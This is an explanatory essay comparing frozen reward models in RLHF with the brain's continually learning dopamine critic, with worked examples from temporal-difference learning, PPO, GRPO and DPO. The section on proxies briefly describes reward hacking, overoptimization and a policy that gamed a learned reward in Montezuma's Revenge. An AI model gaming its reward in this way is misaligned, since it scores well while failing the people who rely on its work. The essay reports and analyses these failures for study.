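# Frozen reward models in AI and learning critics in the brain

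## Reward, critic and reward model: what is being compared

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a system tries something, receives a score for how well it went, and becomes more likely to repeat whatever scored high. Neuroscientists use much of the same mathematics to describe how animals learn from reward. Something has to produce the score in both cases, and brains and AI systems do this differently.

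A person's sense of how good things are going to be keeps changing throughout life, alongside what the person knows and does. A child who finds coffee disgusting and birthday parties thrilling may feel the reverse at forty. Developers usually train a chatbot in two stages. They first train a reward model, a network that predicts which answers people will approve of. They then stop training that network and train the chatbot to get high scores from it. Unlike a person's expectations, the reward model usually stays fixed while the chatbot learns.

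The word "evaluator" covers things that do different jobs, which complicates the comparison. The brain's freely learning critic mostly predicts reward, whereas a reward model issues it. This difference is easy to miss when comparing the two.

### Policy, reward function and critic

Someone who has just moved to a new town has to find lunch every day. The policy is the part of a learning system that chooses actions. In the first week this person's policy is to wander, and by the third it is to turn left towards a noodle shop. The reward function produces the reward signal that learning trains the policy to increase. For lunch it is innate, so nobody has to learn to feel good when eating hungry or terrible when they have food poisoning. The critic, or value function, is a learned prediction of future reward. It is why the person's mood lifts slightly when they see no queue at the noodle shop,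 ten minutes before any food arrives.

Suppose the critic predicts a reward of 8, on some scale, from the noodle shop, but the shop changes its cook and lunch turns out to be worth 3. The difference of −5 is a reward prediction error. In the brain, dopamine carries something close to this error signal. The error lowers the prediction, perhaps to 7 after one bad lunch and closer to 3 after several. The policy also changes, because the predicted reward for turning left is now lower. The reward function stays the same, and eating when hungry is as rewarding as before. An essay in the magazine Asterisk about the work of Steve Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, describes the whole brain in roughly these terms. A mostly hardwired part issues the reward signals, and a far more changeable part learns from them and learns to predict them.

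Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on training language models, gives the standard definition of a value function. The value of a situation s is the average total reward that follows from it:

V(s) = average of (r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …)

Here r₁ is the next reward, r₂ is the one after that, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes distant rewards count for less. Unlike reward, which concerns the present moment, value concerns everything that comes after. In chess, for example, the lecture notes *Reward Learning* (Van Roy, 2025) assign a reward of 1 to a win, −1 to a loss and 0 to every other position. Losing a queen therefore brings a reward of 0 but greatly lowers the position's value, because a player without a queen will probably lose.

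From the learner's standpoint, a critic can also be wrong in a way that a reward function cannot. If the critic predicts a reward of 8 and the learner receives 3, the learner can tell that the prediction was wrong, but it has no other number to check the 3 against.

Reward and value need to be kept separate, even though both point towards good things. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025) showed in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* that mixing even a little value into a reward function can ruin the result. In their three-state example, an agent spends most of its time in a waiting state with a reward of 0. From there it can reach a stepping stone with a reward of −1, then a goal with a large reward, after which it returns to waiting. Suppose, for illustration, that the wait averages 100 steps and the goal's reward is 20. Going round the loop then earns 19 every 102 steps on average,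 or about 0.19 per step.

Suppose the designer of the reward function knows that the stepping stone leads somewhere good, and so gives it +1 instead of −1. Standing on the stepping stone forever now earns 1 per step, while going round the loop earns about 0.21. The best policy under the new reward function therefore never reaches the goal, and under the true reward function it earns −1 per step, the worst possible result. Marklund and colleagues proved more generally that, however slight the mixing, this failure will occur if the goal is valuable enough and the wait is long enough. The same +1 in a critic should do much less harm so long as the critic keeps learning, because the agent would receive −1 at each step it stood on the stepping stone, and the critic's prediction would fall.

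### From human comparisons to a reward model

Nobody knows how to write down a reward function for "a good answer", so developers using reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) fit one to people's judgments. A reward model is a network that developers train on human or AI judgments to score outputs, and then use as the reward function.

The process begins with a pretrained language model, which has learned to do little besides continue text. In Lambert's example, the pretrained version of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B continues "The president of the united states in 2006 was" with George W. Bush, then moves on to the governor of Florida, an act about internet gambling and the calendar for 2009. Developers first train such a model on examples of questions with good answers, so that it answers questions instead of just continuing the text. InstructGPT, the 2022 OpenAI model that set the pattern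 for this process, used roughly 10,000 examples.

In the next step, people see a prompt with two or more answers and mark which they prefer. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians with the same title as Lambert's book, Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point out that comparing two answers is often much easier than writing an ideal one. In a pair they quote from a public dataset, two models were asked who the South African president is. One answered "Jacob Zuma". The other named Cyril Ramaphosa, added that political positions can change, and advised checking the latest sources. The person preferred the second answer, presumably because the name was right, but that answer was also longer and more polite, and the label doesn't show which of these decided the choice. A network trained on many thousands of pairs can separate some of these causes, but it may not separate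 correctness from length if the correct answers also tend to be longer.

InstructGPT's labellers ranked between four and nine answers per prompt, which yields between 6 and 36 pairs each time, over about 33,000 prompts. Developers then take a language model, usually the one they have just tuned, and replace its last layer with a small one that outputs a single number. To fit that number to the comparisons they use the Bradley-Terry formula, a model of paired comparisons from 1952. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two answers to the same prompt, then

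P(a person prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

With equal scores, the predicted preference is 50%. A score gap of 1 raises it to about 73%, a gap of 2 to about 88%, and a gap of 3 to about 95%. Training adjusts the network to make the choices people made as probable as possible. The penalty for each pair is minus the logarithm of the probability the formula gives the observed choice. If A leads by 1 and the person chose A, the penalty is 0.31. If the person chose B, the penalty is 1.31, and updates on this pair narrow the gap and then reverse it.

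The formula uses only the difference between scores, so adding 10 to every score doesn't change the result. A score of 4 is therefore meaningful only in comparison with the scores of other answers to the same prompt.

### Training the policy against it

In the last stage the tuned language model becomes the policy. It writes answers to a fresh set of prompts (about 31,000 for InstructGPT), the reward model scores each answer, and an optimizer changes the policy's weights so that high-scoring answers become more likely. This repeats for thousands of batches or more. The objective has two terms:

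maximize: average of r(x, y) − β × KL(π ‖ π₀)

Here x is a prompt, y is the policy's answer and r is the reward model's score. The policy is π, and π₀ is a frozen copy of the model from before this stage. The second term is the KL penalty, which grows as the policy's output probabilities move away from those of the starting model. KL stands for Kullback-Leibler divergence, the average of log π(y) − log π₀(y) over answers that the policy writes. If an answer's probability has risen from 1% under the starting model to 10%, its contribution is the logarithm of 10, or about 2.3. With β at 0.1, that answer has to score 0.23 higher to offset the penalty.

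The solution to this objective, which Lambert derives, shows how much β matters. The best policy multiplies the starting model's probability for each answer by e^(r/β), then rescales the results to sum to 1. Suppose two answers are equally likely at the start and one scores 1 higher. With β at 1, the best policy gives the higher-scoring answer 73% of the time and the other 27%, the same split that the Bradley-Terry formula predicts among people. With β at 0.1, the odds become about 22,000 to 1. The policy then almost never gives an answer that more than a quarter of people are predicted to prefer, and a small error in the scores can determine which answer that is.

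The penalty is there largely because people compared answers that the starting model wrote. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes this as the standard set-up, with the penalty keeping the policy close to that kind of text. Training still changes the policy, as it is meant to. *How Neural Reward Models Learn Features for Policy Optimization* (2026) describes the resulting mismatch, in which the reward model learns from one range of answers but its scores matter most for the answers that the optimized policy has come to favour.

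In PPO (proximal policy optimization), the algorithm behind many early RLHF systems, this stage uses a fourth network besides the policy, the reward model and the frozen copy. This network is a value function that keeps learning from the policy's latest answers. RLHF with PPO therefore already contains a critic in the strict sense, since the value function learns to predict the frozen reward model's scores. Several popular alternatives to PPO don't use one.

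Developers also no longer train chatbots with RLHF alone. Lambert treats it as one part of a longer process that includes training on tasks where an automatic checker, such as a set of unit tests for code, supplies the reward. Leading models now go through many rounds of training, and a developer can fit a new reward model between rounds. "Frozen" therefore means only that the reward model does not change while the policy is training against it.

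### What can go wrong with a proxy

Overoptimization is training past the point where a higher proxy score still means better behaviour. The reward model's scores keep rising while the quality of the answers, as people would judge it, levels off and then falls.

Reward hacking is getting high reward in ways the designer did not want. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a shift in the policy's probabilities, caused by training, towards outputs that raise the proxy reward and lower the true one.

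An early experiment with human comparisons, which Van Roy recounts, shows how a reward model can lead to this even when people label carefully. In 2017 Paul Christiano and colleagues fitted a reward function to people's choices between short clips of the video game Montezuma's Revenge, in which the player has to climb a ladder to reach a key they need. The trained policy climbed to the top of the ladder and got stuck there. Van Roy's explanation is that people favour clips that show progress towards the key because they can foresee what it leads to, whereas the fitting method assumed they were reporting only the reward inside each clip. On this account, their predictions of later reward ended up in the reward function, which then rewarded the policy for being at the top of the ladder. If that is right, a reward model partly copies the critics of the people who labelled its data, and once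 it is frozen, later experience can no longer correct what it copied.

Van Roy suggests that the system keep learning about reward while it acts. He argues that in a complicated enough setting, no one can collect enough data beforehand to get the reward function right. His example is King Midas, who wished for everything he touched to turn to gold. The story could have ended well, he says, if the genie had asked whether the king meant food too. This argument supports getting new information from people, but an evaluator can keep updating without any.

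### The argument from human development

The way humans grow up makes some people optimistic about AI that learns from reward. Babies start with innate rewards that are crude compared with adult values, such as food, warmth, relief from pain and the company of others, and evolution settled most of these long ago. Yet most children become adults who care about other people, and many of those adults turn down things that innate reward alone would favour, such as addictive drugs. On this argument, that happens largely because the critic learns from those simple rewards, alongside the rest of the brain, until it can respond to things like friendship and fairness. AI could then develop good values in a similar way, especially if its evaluator kept learning while the policy did.

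## How the brain's critic learns together with the rest of the brain

Temporal-difference learning is the standard account of how a critic that starts out valuing food and warmth could come to value friendship and fairness. Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto introduced it in the 1980s as a method for computers, building on psychologists' models of animal learning. In the 1990s, neuroscientists noticed that certain neurons in monkeys fired much as its equations predicted (Dudhabhate and Costa, 2026, *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors*).

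### The temporal-difference error

In the noodle-shop example, the newcomer corrected a prediction only after eating a bad lunch. Many rewards arrive long after the choice that led to them, which makes it hard to learn from the reward alone. A temporal-difference learner compares each prediction with the one that follows it, and learns from any change:

δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

Here s is the situation the learner is leaving, s′ is the one it enters, r is the reward it receives on the way, and γ again makes later rewards count for less. Lloyd and Dayan (2015), in *Tamping Ramping*, present the formula as a check on consistency. If the critic's predictions are right, V(s) equals the average of r + γV(s′), because the value of being somewhere is the next reward plus the discounted value of wherever that leads. The error δ is the amount by which one step of experience departs from this. After each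 step the critic moves its prediction part of the way:

V(s) ← V(s) + αδ

The learning rate α is a number between 0 and 1.

Suppose a rat sees a light and then gets food. The food is worth 1, α is 0.5, and γ is 1 to keep the arithmetic simple. The light comes on at unpredictable moments, so the value of the time before it stays at about 0. The experimenter gives the rat food on the first two trials and withholds it on the third.

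| Trial | V(light) before | δ when the light comes on | δ when food is due | V(light) after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, food | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 2, food | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| 3, no food | 0.75 | 0.75 | −0.75 | 0.375 |

On the first trial the food is a complete surprise. On the second it is only half as surprising, and the light now produces a positive error of its own. If the food kept coming, V(light) would approach 1, and nearly all of the error would occur at the light instead of at the food. On the third trial no food comes, so δ is −0.75 at the moment when it usually arrives, and the prediction falls.

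Suppose V(light) is back at 0.75, and a tone sounds before the light for the first time. When the light comes on, δ is 0.75 − 0, so V(tone) rises to 0.375 before the rat eats. Value can spread in this way from food to things that lead to food, and then to things that lead to those. The argument from human development depends on value spreading through a very long chain of such steps.

### How one error trains both critic and actor

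The same δ can train the actor, the part that holds the policy. In Mikhael and Bogacz's (2016) version in *Learning Reward Uncertainty in the Basal Ganglia*, the learner has a tendency to take each action, and after acting it adds αδ to the tendency for the action it took. The critic's prediction changes no matter which action the learner took.

Suppose the light now comes with two levers. The left one gives food and the right one gives nothing. The rat presses left on the first two trials, which brings both V(light) and its tendency to press left to 0.75. On the third trial it presses right and gets nothing, so δ is −0.75. The critic lowers V(light) to 0.375. The actor lowers the tendency to press right from 0 to −0.375 and does not change the tendency to press left. On the fourth trial the rat presses left again. The food is 0.625 better than predicted, so the tendency to press left rises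 to about 1.06 and V(light) to about 0.69.

Each part changes what the other has to learn. If the rat pressed levers at random, V(light) would stay around 0.5. As the rat comes to press left every time, V(light) climbs towards 1. *Dynamics of striatal action selection and reinforcement learning* points out that such predictions assume the learner will keep acting roughly as it did while learning them. If the critic had stopped learning when V(light) was 0.5, it would have kept scoring every left press as 0.5 better than expected, even once the rat pressed left every time.

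### Where the parts sit in the brain

Most neurons that release dopamine are in two neighbouring areas of the midbrain, the ventral tegmental area and the substantia nigra. Many of them send axons to the striatum, a large structure under the cortex that is part of the basal ganglia.

In 1997 Wolfram Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague described recordings from these neurons in monkeys. Dudhabhate and Costa report that 55% to 80% of the neurons followed the pattern in the table above. They fired more at an unexpected reward or a cue that predicted one, kept firing at the same rate when a reward was fully expected, and fired less when an expected reward failed to come.

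Recordings like these can't show that the signal causes learning. To test that, researchers used an effect that Leon Kamin discovered in rats in the 1960s. If a rat already knows that a light predicts food, and a tone then starts to accompany the light, the rat learns almost nothing about the tone. The formula explains this because the rat already expects the food, so δ is 0 and there is nothing to learn from. In 2013 Elizabeth Steinberg and colleagues genetically modified rats' dopamine neurons so that light would make them fire, and stimulated them in an experiment of this kind. The artificial signal was enough to make the rats learn about the second cue. *VTA dopamine neuron activity produces spatially organized value representations* lists related findings that stimulating these neurons after an action can lead an animal to repeat it, and that inhibiting them can stop a natural reward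 from reinforcing behavior.

Neuroscientists have divided the striatum into critic and actor in two ways. Lloyd and Dayan describe a critic in the ventral (lower) striatum, which includes the nucleus accumbens, and an actor in the dorsal (upper) striatum. Mikhael and Bogacz use a finer division, with the critic in small islands of tissue called patches, or striosomes, and the actor in the surrounding matrix, which makes up about 85% of the striatum. The two divisions partly agree because patches are more common in the ventral striatum.

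On either map, the critic and actor need to receive the same error. *Morphological elucidation of basal ganglia circuits contributing reward prediction* (Fujiyama, Takahashi and Karube, 2015) reviews work that traced single dopamine neurons in full. Every neuron traced reached both patches and matrix, so identical signals could arrive at critic and actor together. Both also get input from the cortex, but patches get it mainly from regions concerned with emotion and bodily state, while the matrix gets it from a wide area that includes the regions for movement and touch. It is less clear how the critic's prediction reaches the dopamine neurons, which need it to compute δ. One study the review cites found that neurons in the striatum, including those in patches, connect to dopamine neurons only very weakly.

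### Two tests of the actor-critic account

A brain could also produce signals like these without actor-critic learning, by learning a separate value for each action instead of a value for the situation as a whole. In most experiments the two methods would produce nearly the same errors. Colas, Pauli and colleagues (2017), in *Distinct prediction errors in mesostriatal circuits of the human brain mediate learning*, designed a task to distinguish them. Thirty-nine people in a brain scanner saw abstract patterns that led, with fixed probabilities, to other patterns and then to money or nothing. On about half the trials they chose between two actions. On the rest they only watched, so they could learn the value of a pattern but not of an action.

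The researchers excluded four people whose choices did not depend on the results, and analysed the other 35. Activity in the ventral striatum followed the error in the value of situations, as expected of a critic, but it also followed the error in the value of actions. Among the 20 people who clearly learned the task, activity in the substantia nigra and dorsal striatum also followed the situation error, which is consistent with a single critic's error reaching both parts of the striatum.

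This evidence is weaker than it may sound. When Colas and colleagues compared the two kinds of error directly in the midbrain, neither explained the activity significantly better than the other. A plain action-value model also predicted people's choices almost as well as the model that combined both methods. Colas and colleagues conclude that the brain probably runs an actor-critic system and an action-value system side by side.

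*A hardwired neural circuit for temporal difference learning* (Campbell, Ra and colleagues, 2025) gets closer to the mechanism with an experiment in mice that replaced food with dopamine itself. On 75% of trials, one odour was followed by a pulse of light that made axons in the nucleus accumbens release dopamine, while a second odour was followed by nothing. Over training, dopamine in the five mice began to rise at the first odour and to dip when the pulse failed to come, though these responses were small, about 5% of the response to an unexpected drop of water. Over the same period, neurons in the nucleus accumbens with D1 dopamine receptors behaved as a critic's prediction should. They responded more and more to the first odour, but did not respond to the dopamine pulse itself.

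Campbell and colleagues then used a drug to silence the nucleus accumbens in mice that had learned to expect real water after an odour. The dopamine neurons responded less to the odour and far more to the water that followed it, but their response to unpredicted water did not change. The drug had apparently disabled the critic, so the neurons again responded to the predicted water as if it were unexpected.

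### A critic can only use what the brain represents

In the worked example, the rat already knew what a light was. An animal new to a task has to learn which features of the world matter, and the critic's predictions can only be as good as the features available to it. The critic therefore learns together with the rest of the brain, not just with the actor.

Liebana, Laffere and colleagues (2025), in *Dopamine encodes deep network teaching signals for individual learning trajectories*, followed mice from their first day on a task until they were experts. A striped pattern appeared on the left or right of a screen, and the mouse turned a wheel to bring it to the centre for a drop of water. Of 40 mice, 30 learned to choose correctly at least 70% of the time, typically after 19 days. The mice learned different strategies. Some learned to recognise the pattern on both sides, while others recognised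 it on one side only and made the opposite choice whenever they didn't see it there. Both strategies worked about equally well, and a mouse's bias in the first days predicted which one it would use weeks later.

Dopamine in the dorsal striatum depended on each mouse's strategy. In a mouse that used only the right-hand pattern, dopamine rose when that pattern appeared but barely changed when the left-hand one did, even though the mouse was now earning water just as reliably on left-hand trials. Water on those trials still produced a large dopamine response, as if it were unexpected. So a critic can learn for weeks and still fail to learn a regularity that the animal's behaviour exploits.

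Standard models with a fixed list of situations could not reproduce this, but a network that learned its own features could. The network needed several error signals, each training a different part of it, rather than the single error signal in the textbook account.

### Rival accounts of dopamine

Dudhabhate and Costa say the resemblance between dopamine and reward prediction errors is probably one of the most replicated findings in neuroscience. They also think researchers may soon overhaul or abandon the temporal-difference theory. Dopamine neurons vary, and the resemblance is clearest in those that run from the ventral tegmental area to the ventral striatum.

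Some of the findings that seem to conflict with the standard theory may be compatible with it. In 2013 Mark Howe and colleagues found that dopamine rises steadily as a rat runs through a maze towards a reward it fully expects. According to the table, an expected reward should have produced a burst at the start and then very little. Lloyd and Dayan offer three explanations that keep most of the standard theory. Dudhabhate and Costa describe a simpler one, in which the rat's estimate of value rises more and more steeply near the goal, so each step still produces a positive error.

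In the worked example, α was 0.5 however long the rat waited between trials. But Burke, Taylor and colleagues (2026), in *Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning*, found that mice learned in fewer trials when the trials were further apart. They taught two groups of 19 mice that a short tone predicted sugar water, with one minute between trials for the first group and ten for the second. The first group needed 94 trials on average before the mice began licking at the tone, and the second needed 8.8, so both took about the same total time. Dopamine responses to the tone appeared after 36 trials in the first group and 3.6 in the second. A temporal-difference model can match these results if α is ten times higher for the second group, but nothing in the standard theory explains why it should be.

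Burke and colleagues favour a model in which animals learn by working backwards from the reward. According to *Mesolimbic dopamine ramps reflect environmental timescales* (Floeder, Jeong and colleagues, 2025), an animal that receives something meaningful searches its memory for what came before. It then compares how often a cue precedes rewards with how often the cue occurs overall.

Coddington, Lindo and Dudman (2023), in *Mesolimbic dopamine adapts the rate of learning from action*, question whether the critic is needed. They filmed nine mice learning to collect sweetened water after a tone, and found that a model that adjusted behaviour directly fitted better than one that learned values first. In their account, the mouse learns from how quickly it gets to the water, and dopamine acts as the learning rate, α, which determines how much it learns from each attempt, while something else supplies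 the error. The size of a mouse's dopamine response to reward in the first 100 trials was related to how fast it collected the water hundreds of trials later, but not to how strongly its dopamine came to respond to the tone.

There is also evidence of learning that ignores value. Greenstreet, Martinez Vergara and colleagues (2025), in *Dopaminergic action prediction errors serve as a value-free teaching signal*, trained mice to go left or right depending on whether they heard mostly low or mostly high notes. In the tail of the striatum, at the back, dopamine rose when the mouse moved, by an amount that did not depend on the size of the reward. The response shrank as the mouse's choice became more predictable from the sound, and grew again when the researchers replaced a familiar sound with white noise. Stimulating dopamine release there made a mouse more likely to repeat the choice it had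 just made when it heard the same sound again. Such a signal alone would strengthen bad habits as readily as good ones. In the paper's simulations, it could not produce reward-guided learning by itself, but it stabilised what had been learned from the ordinary reward prediction error.

Dopamine can accompany errors in predicting even things that don't matter to the animal. In *Striatal dopamine signals errors in prediction across different informational domains*, Costa, Shimbo and colleagues (2025) recorded dopamine in rats as they learned that one neutral cue predicted another, with no reward involved. Dopamine tracked errors in those predictions too.

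These results weaken the comparison with AI to different degrees. If Burke or Costa and their colleagues are right, the brain still has a learned predictor that experience keeps correcting, but the textbook account is wrong about when it learns or what else it predicts. The findings of Coddington and Greenstreet and their colleagues weaken the comparison more, because in them part of the policy learns without a critic. A person's habits may then depend less on a continually updated sense of value than the actor-critic model suggests.

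### What the brain inherits

Steven Byrnes, whose view of the brain the Asterisk essay described, divides the brain into a learning subsystem and a steering subsystem in *[Intro to brain-like-AGI safety] 3. Two subsystems*, last revised in January 2026. His learning subsystem makes up over 90% of the brain's volume and includes the cortex, hippocampus, striatum, amygdala and cerebellum. It contains both the actor and the critic, and it "learns from scratch", meaning that its outputs are useless early in life and gradually become useful through experience. The steering subsystem, which is basically the hypothalamus and brainstem, holds instincts that the genome specifies. Among other things, it sends the learning subsystem innate rewards, which can lead similar learning systems to produce very different animals. In an example Byrnes calls oversimplified, a squirrel's brainstem might reward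 burying nuts, while a human's might reward high social status.

Byrnes bases his argument for a sharp division on what a genome can refer to. Mice run from an expanding dark shape overhead, which is often a bird. The visual cortex might well learn to detect such shapes, but the neurons that do so would differ from mouse to mouse, so no gene can connect them to running away. The mouse therefore needs a second, cruder visual system in the brainstem, wired the same way in every mouse. By the same reasoning, the steering subsystem has no direct access to concepts such as debt or popularity, so nobody inherits a reward for getting out of debt. That goal has to come from innate drives acting on learned concepts, through a process Byrnes regards as complicated. He counts the drives behind altruism and guilt as innate, not only those for food and warmth.

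In Byrnes's account, the learning rules are also inherited, and Campbell and colleagues have direct evidence for this. They stimulated D1 neurons in the nucleus accumbens of untrained mice, using seven different patterns. Dopamine rose when stimulation began and dipped when it ended, and during long, steady stimulation it settled slightly below its normal level. The formula predicts this lower level, because if V stays at 1 and no reward comes, δ is γ − 1, which is −0.1 when γ is 0.9. A circuit that only detected change would settle at zero. The mice had had no chance to learn this calculation, so it and its γ are probably built into the brain's wiring.

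The brain's critic learns its predictions, but the way it turns a change in prediction into a teaching signal seems to be largely fixed, as does most of what it is ultimately trained to predict.

### Herd's account of human values

In *Human preferences as RL critic values*, Seth Herd, who has worked on computational models of the basal ganglia, extends the idea of the critic from laboratory tasks to human values. He suggests that "values" may mean almost the same thing in people as in reinforcement learning, namely estimates of future reward. In the strong version of this idea, when someone says they value freedom, their concept of freedom triggers a release of dopamine, much as the light does in a trained rat. Even finishing one function in a piece of software gets value in this way, because it brings the whole program closer to completion.

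An obvious problem is that people could then reward themselves by daydreaming about freedom all day. Herd answers that a critic can learn to distinguish imagining something from having a plan that will bring it about. Rats learn a simple version of this distinction when they learn that a red light predicts food unless a blue light accompanies it. The error formula also supports this answer, since a daydream followed by nothing produces a negative δ.

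A reader of Herd's post raised a different objection. They don't want heroin even though it would excite their reward system, so inferring their values from the critic's response would give the wrong answer. On this view, part of what a person values is stored in the actor, as a result of everything they have learned. Herd largely accepted that the actor controls much of behaviour, but replied that the critic trained it. He added that when people think about what heroin would do to their lives, the critic evaluates the outcome they imagine.

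As support, Herd cites brain scans that show similar activity in the striatum for social rewards and for money, and evidence that dopamine neurons in monkeys respond to advance information about how much water is coming, even when the monkey can't do anything about it. He acknowledges that the best evidence comes from animals making short, easy predictions, such as expecting a food pellet three seconds after a red light. Measurements in humans are much less precise, and the animal experiments don't involve abstract ideas. The most abstract reward in the experiments described above is money.

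Researchers also disagree about where this critic would be. Herd places it in the amygdala and related areas and treats the basal ganglia as the actor, whereas much of the work above places it in the ventral striatum. Both regions may contribute. Campbell and colleagues suggest that the amygdala matters more when an animal first learns to respond to a cue, and that the nucleus accumbens, part of the ventral striatum, matters more for refining the estimate afterwards.

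Another difficulty is how steeply the critic discounts future rewards. From dopamine responses in mice, Campbell and colleagues estimated the discount factor γ at about 0.53 per second, so a reward five seconds away counts for about 4% of an immediate one. They cite another group's estimate of about 0.9, but even at that rate a reward a minute away counts for less than 1%. A critic with either discount factor could not by itself motivate people to save for a pension.

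Herd's proposal contains a possible way round this. He compares planning to chess, where a player looks a few moves ahead and judges the position without playing the game out to the end. If the critic responds to thoughts as well as to lights and odours, it could judge a distant outcome, such as old age, when a person imagines it. A person's long-term values would then depend heavily on what the rest of the brain can imagine, and on whether they think to imagine it.

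## Which part of an AI system matches which part of the brain

The reward model in RLHF has the same role as innate reward in the brain. Both provide reward, and innate reward, like the frozen reward model, hardly changes within a lifetime. The brain's critic, which keeps learning, corresponds to the value network that PPO trains alongside the policy. People who contrast human learning with RLHF often compare the critic with the reward model instead.

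### PPO's value network is a critic

A chatbot writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. PPO treats each token as an action and the text so far as the situation. *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (2026) describes the usual arrangement, in which the reward model scores only the finished answer, every earlier token earns 0, and γ is 1. After each token, the value network predicts the finished answer's score, and PPO computes an error δ from these predictions. *Start Classifying* (2026), a paper on critics for language models, calculates δ with the same temporal-difference formula that described the rat.

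Suppose a user asks for the capital of Australia, and the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Early in training the policy writes "Canberra" half the time and "Sydney" the other half, so after "The capital of Australia is" the value network predicts 0.5. If the next token is "Canberra", the prediction rises to 0.9 and δ is 0.4. If it is "Sydney", the prediction drops to 0.1 and δ is −0.4. When the answer ends and the reward arrives, δ is only 0.1 for "Canberra" and −0.1 for "Sydney". The token that determines whether the answer is right therefore gets most of the credit or blame, before any reward arrives.

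PPO calculates a token's credit by adding its error to all the later errors, multiplying an error that comes n tokens later by (γλ)ⁿ. The setting λ, between 0 and 1, determines how much PPO relies on the critic's later predictions. At λ = 0, "Canberra" gets a credit of 0.4, which depends entirely on the prediction of 0.9. At λ = 1, it gets 0.5, the final reward minus the prediction made just before the token.

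As training continues, the policy learns to write "Canberra" almost every time, so the correct prediction after "is" climbs from 0.5 towards 1, while the reward for a right answer stays at 1. *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* explains that PPO updates the value network after every batch of answers because the score it has to predict depends on what the policy now does, and that developers keep the reward model fixed to give the policy a target that doesn't move. The rat's critic had to keep learning for the same reason as the value network.

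A value network matches the brain's critic only in part. The brain's critic works throughout life and, if Herd is right, helps a person decide by evaluating the outcomes they imagine. A value network affects the policy only through training, and the finished chatbot generates text without one.

A value network, or critic, can also use information that the policy never gets. *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026) describes a coding model whose developers can give the critic information such as final rewards and test results during training. The mice that Liebana and colleagues followed had no such extra information.

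### A learned evaluator in the place of innate reward

A reward model plays the same role as innate reward in the brain, but the two differ in what they can respond to. According to Byrnes, the genome, which specifies innate reward, can't refer to concepts such as debt. A reward model can easily respond to such concepts because it starts as a pretrained language model that already represents them.

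NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) is a recent example. The company trained Qwen3-235B, a large language model from Alibaba, to judge answers, using two human preference datasets and some synthetic safety data. This made it a generative reward model, which writes out an assessment instead of only producing a number. NVIDIA used reinforcement learning for this training too, so the evaluator was itself a policy, rewarded for its judgments, before it became the reward function for another model. According to the report, generative reward models generalize better than Bradley-Terry models, which lowers the risk of reward hacking.

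If a reward model partly copies its labellers' critics, as the Montezuma's Revenge experiment suggests, it is more like a copy of mature human judgment at one date than like hunger or pain. Training then gives this copy the role that innate reward has in the brain. The copy can reward far subtler things than food and warmth, but it also repeats the labellers' mistakes and adds copying errors of its own.

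Innate reward may also depend partly on learning. *[Advanced Intro to AI Alignment] 2. What Values May an AI Learn?* describes a theory in which the brain's reward function has some access to what the learning subsystem represents. On this theory, imagining a friend finding out about a lie produces negative reward, even in someone who thinks the friend will never find out. The rule would be innate but some of its inputs learned, so what a child finds rewarding would change as the child came to understand other people better. The theory is one of several, and the essay notes that nobody yet has a good theory of how human preferences work.

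### Training without a critic

Many developers have stopped using PPO's value network because it uses a lot of memory and is often inaccurate. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of a policy with 70 billion weights, which takes up 140 gigabytes, and a separate value network of the same size doubles that. Developers can save the extra memory by adding a value output to the policy's own network. As Herd points out in *Human preferences as RL critic values*, the AlphaZero family of game-playing systems does this, which lets the critic use everything the actor has learned to represent.

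Sharing a network doesn't make the critic's predictions good. The final score is hard to predict from half an answer, and early in training the critic's guesses are noisy enough to push the policy in the wrong direction. *T1* (2026), which describes an agent that works through a computer's command line, addressed this by training the critic beforehand. It trained a policy and a value network together for one pass through a dataset, then kept only the value network and used it to start one of the main runs. It also tracked how well the critic predicted, since a bad enough critic adds noise to the policy's updates instead of removing it.

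Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek introduced with its DeepSeekMath model, replaces the value network with a comparison among answers. The policy generates a group of answers to the same prompt. To calculate each answer's credit, GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward from the answer's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. If four answers to a question about Australia's capital receive rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 0, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. The right answer gets a credit of about 1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Every token in an answer receives the same credit, so each token in "The capital of Australia is" gets as much as each token in "Canberra".

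The group's mean estimates how well the current policy does on this prompt, which is what a critic would predict at the start of the answer. It can't go out of date, because GRPO computes it from answers the policy has just written and discards it after the update. An AI system can therefore compare each result with what its current policy would usually achieve, without a learned critic. An animal can't repeat the same moment many times and average the results, so it has to carry its expectations from one occasion to the next, which requires something like a learned critic.

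Dividing by the standard deviation has a loose parallel in the brain. Herd mentions that the dopamine response to a reward depends on the animal's recent rewards. Four food pellets produce a large response in an animal that has never had more than four in the experiment, but only about four-tenths of that response in an animal that has sometimes had ten. Similarly, in GRPO the credit for a given reward depends on what the other answers in the group earned.

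Direct preference optimization (DPO) removes both the value network and the reward model from training, which leaves no separate evaluator to match with any part of the brain. The policy learns from a fixed set of human comparisons, with a frozen copy of the starting model as a reference. It generates no new answers during training, so it can't find anything outside that set.

A policy may still do some evaluation itself. *[Advanced Intro to AI Alignment] 2. What Values May an AI Learn?* points out that current language models don't have separate components for modelling the world, choosing actions and judging outcomes. They learn to reason towards goals starting from human text. If a chatbot trained with GRPO notices that its half-finished proof is going badly, that assessment comes from the policy.

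### Automatic checkers

An automatic checker replaces the reward model as the source of reward. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) notes that checkers include answer verifiers and theorem provers as well as unit tests. Training with rewards from these checkers is usually called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.

A checker resembles innate reward more closely than a reward model does. The checker has no learned weights, responds to something narrow, and always scores the same result the same way. But an animal has one set of innate rewards for life, whereas developers write a new checker for each kind of task, based on what they count as success.

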